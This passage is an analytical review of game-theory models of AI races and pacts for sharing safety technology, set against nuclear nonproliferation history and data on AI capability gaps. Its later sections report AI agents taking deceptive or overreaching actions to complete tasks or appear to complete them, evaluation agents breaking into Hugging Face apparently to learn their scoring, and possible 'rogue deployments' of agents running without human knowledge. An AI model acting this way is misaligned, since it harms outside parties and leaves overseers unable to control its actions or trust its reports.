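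Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential for winning over the countries that had to give something up. Swango himself reports that non-aligned states and the superpowers' own allies said they couldn't join unless they got something in return. So both sides may be right about 1968, since states can insist on a concession that the superpowers lose little by making.

But besides paying the laggard, the pact in the model has to take the technology away if the laggard breaks the deal. If the laggard can get the same help without signing, the help gives it no reason for restraint. The treaty moved closer to this kind of pact after India's nuclear test in 1974. Stafford and Trager cite research by Gibbons, who found that most major suppliers then made their help conditional on joining nonproliferation agreements, and that this persuaded some states to join.

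Historians also disagree about whom the superpowers wanted to stop. *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (Miller 2015) describes several explanations. In his 2009 dissertation, Swango argued that the main targets were West Germany and India, and that the treaty applied to all countries only so that it would look fair. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers wanted to keep their allies dependent on them. Miller emphasizes China's first nuclear test in 1964, which suggested that even a poor country could build a bomb and made American officials fear that others would follow.

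In each account, the leaders acted because other states were close to getting nuclear weapons, as the model would predict. The model can also explain why the superpowers didn't build a strong regime in the 1950s, when their lead was greatest, which Miller finds puzzling in the review forum. A leader that far ahead has little reason to make concessions in a bargain with other states. But the model also implies that such a leader would share nothing, and both superpowers spread nuclear technology to client states in those years without such a bargain.

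The treaty's success is hard to attribute to any one cause. Intelligence agencies had warned that as many as 15 countries had incentives to acquire nuclear weapons, but only five more acquired them after 1968. The National Security Archive calls the treaty's contribution to this debatable. Gavin points out in the forum that the superpowers also threatened sanctions and extended nuclear protection to their allies. Stafford and Trager's model does not include sanctions or nuclear protection.

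### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, gives a reason to doubt the model's assumption that shared knowledge carries no risk. He analyzed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. He found this even for help that seems innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

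Stafford and Trager acknowledge this result and note that Fuhrmann also found that states in the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. They cite Kroenig as further evidence about civilian assistance, but the finding in Kroenig (2009), *Importing the Bomb*, concerns what he calls sensitive assistance, such as France's help to Israel, which included a plutonium-producing reactor, a plant for extracting the plutonium and a weapon design. Of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, three (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig said at an event summarized by the Carnegie Endowment (2010) that helping with an ordinary light-water reactor was less of a threat.

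Stafford and Trager say civilian assistance helped persuade Egypt not to build a bomb. Kroenig, however, says Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive nuclear help and got it from neither. If he is right, refusing to share the most dangerous technology achieved at least part of what the pact is meant to achieve by sharing.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) is more reassuring. It finds that states that had nuclear power plants, or were building them, were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Among states that did seek them, those with power programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller agrees that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build. But foreign intelligence agencies can watch the programme's purchases, buildings and scientists, and sanctions do more damage because the country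 has more to lose.

These studies are partly compatible because they count different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements, Kroenig counts transfers of sensitive technology, and Miller counts countries with power programmes. Another problem for all three is that countries choose whether to ask for help. A state that already wants a bomb has a reason to sign a civilian agreement, so part of Fuhrmann's result may reflect that existing aim.

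In Stafford and Trager's extension with hidden research, the leader sees nothing unless the laggard causes a failure. Miller's explanation adds the possibility that transfers themselves make the laggard easier to watch. If they do, a sharing pact could be harder to cheat on than the extension implies. But Miller attributes much of the restraint to governments that worried about proliferation and acted on that worry, so his evidence doesn't show that sharing would be safe without inspections.

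### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Sharing is easier to justify when the technology only makes a rival's weapons safer. During the Cold War, the United States developed electronic locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without permission and shared the technology with the Soviet Union, as Trager (2022) recalls in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*. But states have also withheld such help, even though an accidental nuclear explosion would endanger them too.

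Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, attributes the difference partly to the technology's complexity. A state can explain a simple method without revealing much else. To share a complex one, scientists have to pass on practical know-how in person without giving away weapons secrets, which requires trust built through earlier technical cooperation. In his case studies, the United States shared simple methods with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and complex ones with Russia from 1994. It withheld complex methods from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan after its 1998 tests.

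In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader can transfer any discovery instantly and loses only its advantage by doing so. Ding's cases suggest that a willing leader may still be unable to share the most useful safety methods with a rival it hardly knows. If AI safety methods are similarly hard to pass on, two governments that hope to share them in an emergency would have to start working together well before it. China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing about ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026). Experts still meet there unofficially, most recently in July 2026.

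### How far behind the followers are

For AI, the gap between leaders and followers is the easiest quantity in the race models to measure. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single capability score. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

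The four-month estimate may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and this could make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

The analysis records a gap whenever an open model reaches a score that a closed model reached earlier. It dates the gap to the open model's release, so Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, produced a gap of ten months on one test even though the model itself was less than ten months behind. The method leaves out scores that no open model has reached yet, where open models may be furthest behind. Because few tests include every model, the analysts have to judge whether an earlier model would have changed the result.

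A lag in months also has to be translated into a difference in ability. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete by how long they take a skilled person. That length was doubling every three to four months. At that pace, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks 40% to 50% as long, and a model eight months behind can handle tasks 16% to 25% as long.

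To find the gap in Stafford and Trager's model, one also needs to know how far away TAI is. In their example, the leader needs ten more discoveries on average. If that takes it 20 months, each discovery takes two months, and a four-month lag is a gap of two. Other timelines give other gaps:

| Leader's average time to TAI | Gap if the lag is four months | Gap if the lag is eight months |
|---|---|---|
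| 10 months | 4 | 8 |
| 20 months | 2 | 4 |
| 40 months | 1 | 2 |

With the example values, the pact works only at a gap of two. The table can't show where a real pact would work, because the other parameters would also change with the length of a discovery. But it shows that two governments could agree on the measured lag and still disagree about whether a deal makes sense, if they expect TAI at different times.

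Epoch AI's figure also compares the best model in one group with the best model in another. It is a poor measure of the distance between the first and second companies, which could be weeks. That smaller distance matters more for models of races between close rivals, such as Gan's three evenly matched companies. With Gan's value for a head start, a four-month lead over two tied rivals raises a company's chance of winning from 33% to 40%, so even the larger gap would leave the leader more likely to lose than to win.

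### How fast methods spread

The same four-month lag is the best available indicator of how fast knowledge spreads. Followers can read publications, study open models, train on a leader's outputs or hire its staff. They can also make the discoveries themselves, and the lag alone doesn't show how they caught up.

The rule in which a follower copies a fixed fraction of the gap shows how wide the range is. Suppose the follower stays exactly four months behind. Each month the leader makes one month of progress, and the follower has to match it through its own research and copying combined:

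| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's pace | Share of the gap it must copy each month |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 0% | 25% |

A stable four-month lag could mean that the follower copies almost nothing or that it does no original work. If the leader became more secretive, the first kind of follower would fall slightly further behind, while the second would stop advancing.

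A longer record could help tell them apart. Under Stafford and Trager's rules without sharing, the gap wanders at random. If a discovery takes two months, the lag between two equally active rivals would typically change by about five months within a year. If followers mainly copy, the lag should return to its usual size after each jump by the leader. But this wouldn't show how they copy. To find that out, researchers would need to compare how quickly followers reproduce methods that are published, methods that users can infer from a product's outputs, and methods that only the leader's staff know.

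The release of open AI models contradicts one feature of the theoretical models of sharing. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader gives old discoveries to a laggard that has stopped competing. In the AI industry, followers give their models to everyone, including the leaders, while they continue to race. They may want users, influence or outside help, none of which appears in the theoretical model. A two-player model also can't include the fact that open releases can bring dangerous abilities to the public a few months after they first appear in a closed product, whatever the leading companies decide.

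### What companies hold back

Comparisons of released models leave out models that companies are still using only internally. If the leader holds its models back three months longer than the follower does, a public lag of four months corresponds to a real lag of seven.

The best-documented figure for this delay is only a lower bound. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release, but OpenAI may have used some version of the model for much longer. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* describes METR's four weeks as apparently the longest documented testing period among recent models. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a campaign group's commentary, describes the delay as "often months", which is not a measurement.

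Fudenberg and Koh's result about secret leads depends on the length of the lag. In their example with strong rivalry, a one-month lag has little effect, but an eight-month lag disrupts mutual restraint at any hazard up to about 6% a year.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that outsiders can see some of what companies keep internal. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI. The companies did not have the right to approve the final report.

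METR's assessment would still be a poor way for rivals to check on each other. A company could leave at any point before approving the release of its private information, and nobody would be told. Companies could also remove or anonymize this information, and METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies. The assessment covered the four weeks ending on 16 March. METR published the report in May and tentatively planned the next round for late 2026, so a company that sped up on 17 March could expect the assessments not to detect it for more than six months.

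These facts contradict the assumption that each player sees its rival's current knowledge, which is made in Stafford and Trager's baseline model and several others. Versions in which players learn about each other late or not at all are more realistic. Companies may know more about their rivals through hiring or industry gossip, but outsiders can't easily tell.

### Harm to outsiders

Applying Stafford and Trager's model requires estimates of the chance that a period of research causes a failure and of the loss that a failure causes. The AI industry has a growing list of incidents but no reliable estimate of how often they occur. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes cases in which AI agents went beyond what their users had asked or concealed what they had done. METR gathered these cases from companies' published safety documents and private reports, and from its own tests. It found that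 agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have completed them.

The collection depends on what companies notice and choose to report, so a more open company can look worse than a secretive one. It also mixes real use with tests, and most overreach inside a test harms nobody. Calculating a rate would require knowing the total number of tasks the agents attempted. Even then, serious incidents are rare enough that chance could distort the rate. If a complete record contained five in a year, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about two to twelve a year.

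In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them.

The break-in happened during testing. This supports Stafford and Trager's choice to let research cause failures, and it contradicts the assumption in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that only deployment is dangerous. It fits less well with the assumption that failures happen independently. A single evaluation led hundreds of agents into the same attack, which could count as one failure or as hundreds.

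Hugging Face, which suffered the harm, isn't competing to build the most advanced model. In Stafford and Trager's equations, the leader pays the laggard to stop partly because it fears losing the race to TAI and partly because the laggard's failures hurt it. If most failures hurt bystanders instead, even great harm might not make either rival more willing to agree to a pact. Liability or regulation could make companies bear more of that cost, but the model includes neither.

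### Values that nobody has measured

The largest dangers in these models have no incident record, since a disaster ends the game. METR's risk report judged that in early 2026, internal AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against a company's efforts to find and stop it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. This supports models in which the hazard rises with capability, but it doesn't establish whether the hazard in a given year is 1% or 10%, and many of Fudenberg and Koh's results change within that range.

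Nobody can observe what winning or losing the race to TAI would be worth to a government, or the chance that the next discovery is TAI. Officials' statements are weak evidence of what the outcome is worth, because a state gains from exaggerating its determination. Past races are little help in estimating the chance of TAI, since nobody has reached it.

The value of an ordinary discovery should be easier to estimate. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader's benefit from a discovery halves once the follower has it too. When an open model matches an older closed one, economists could measure how far the closed model's price and revenue fall. They would have to separate the open model's effect from that of the leader's own newer models, and companies would have to disclose revenue for each model.
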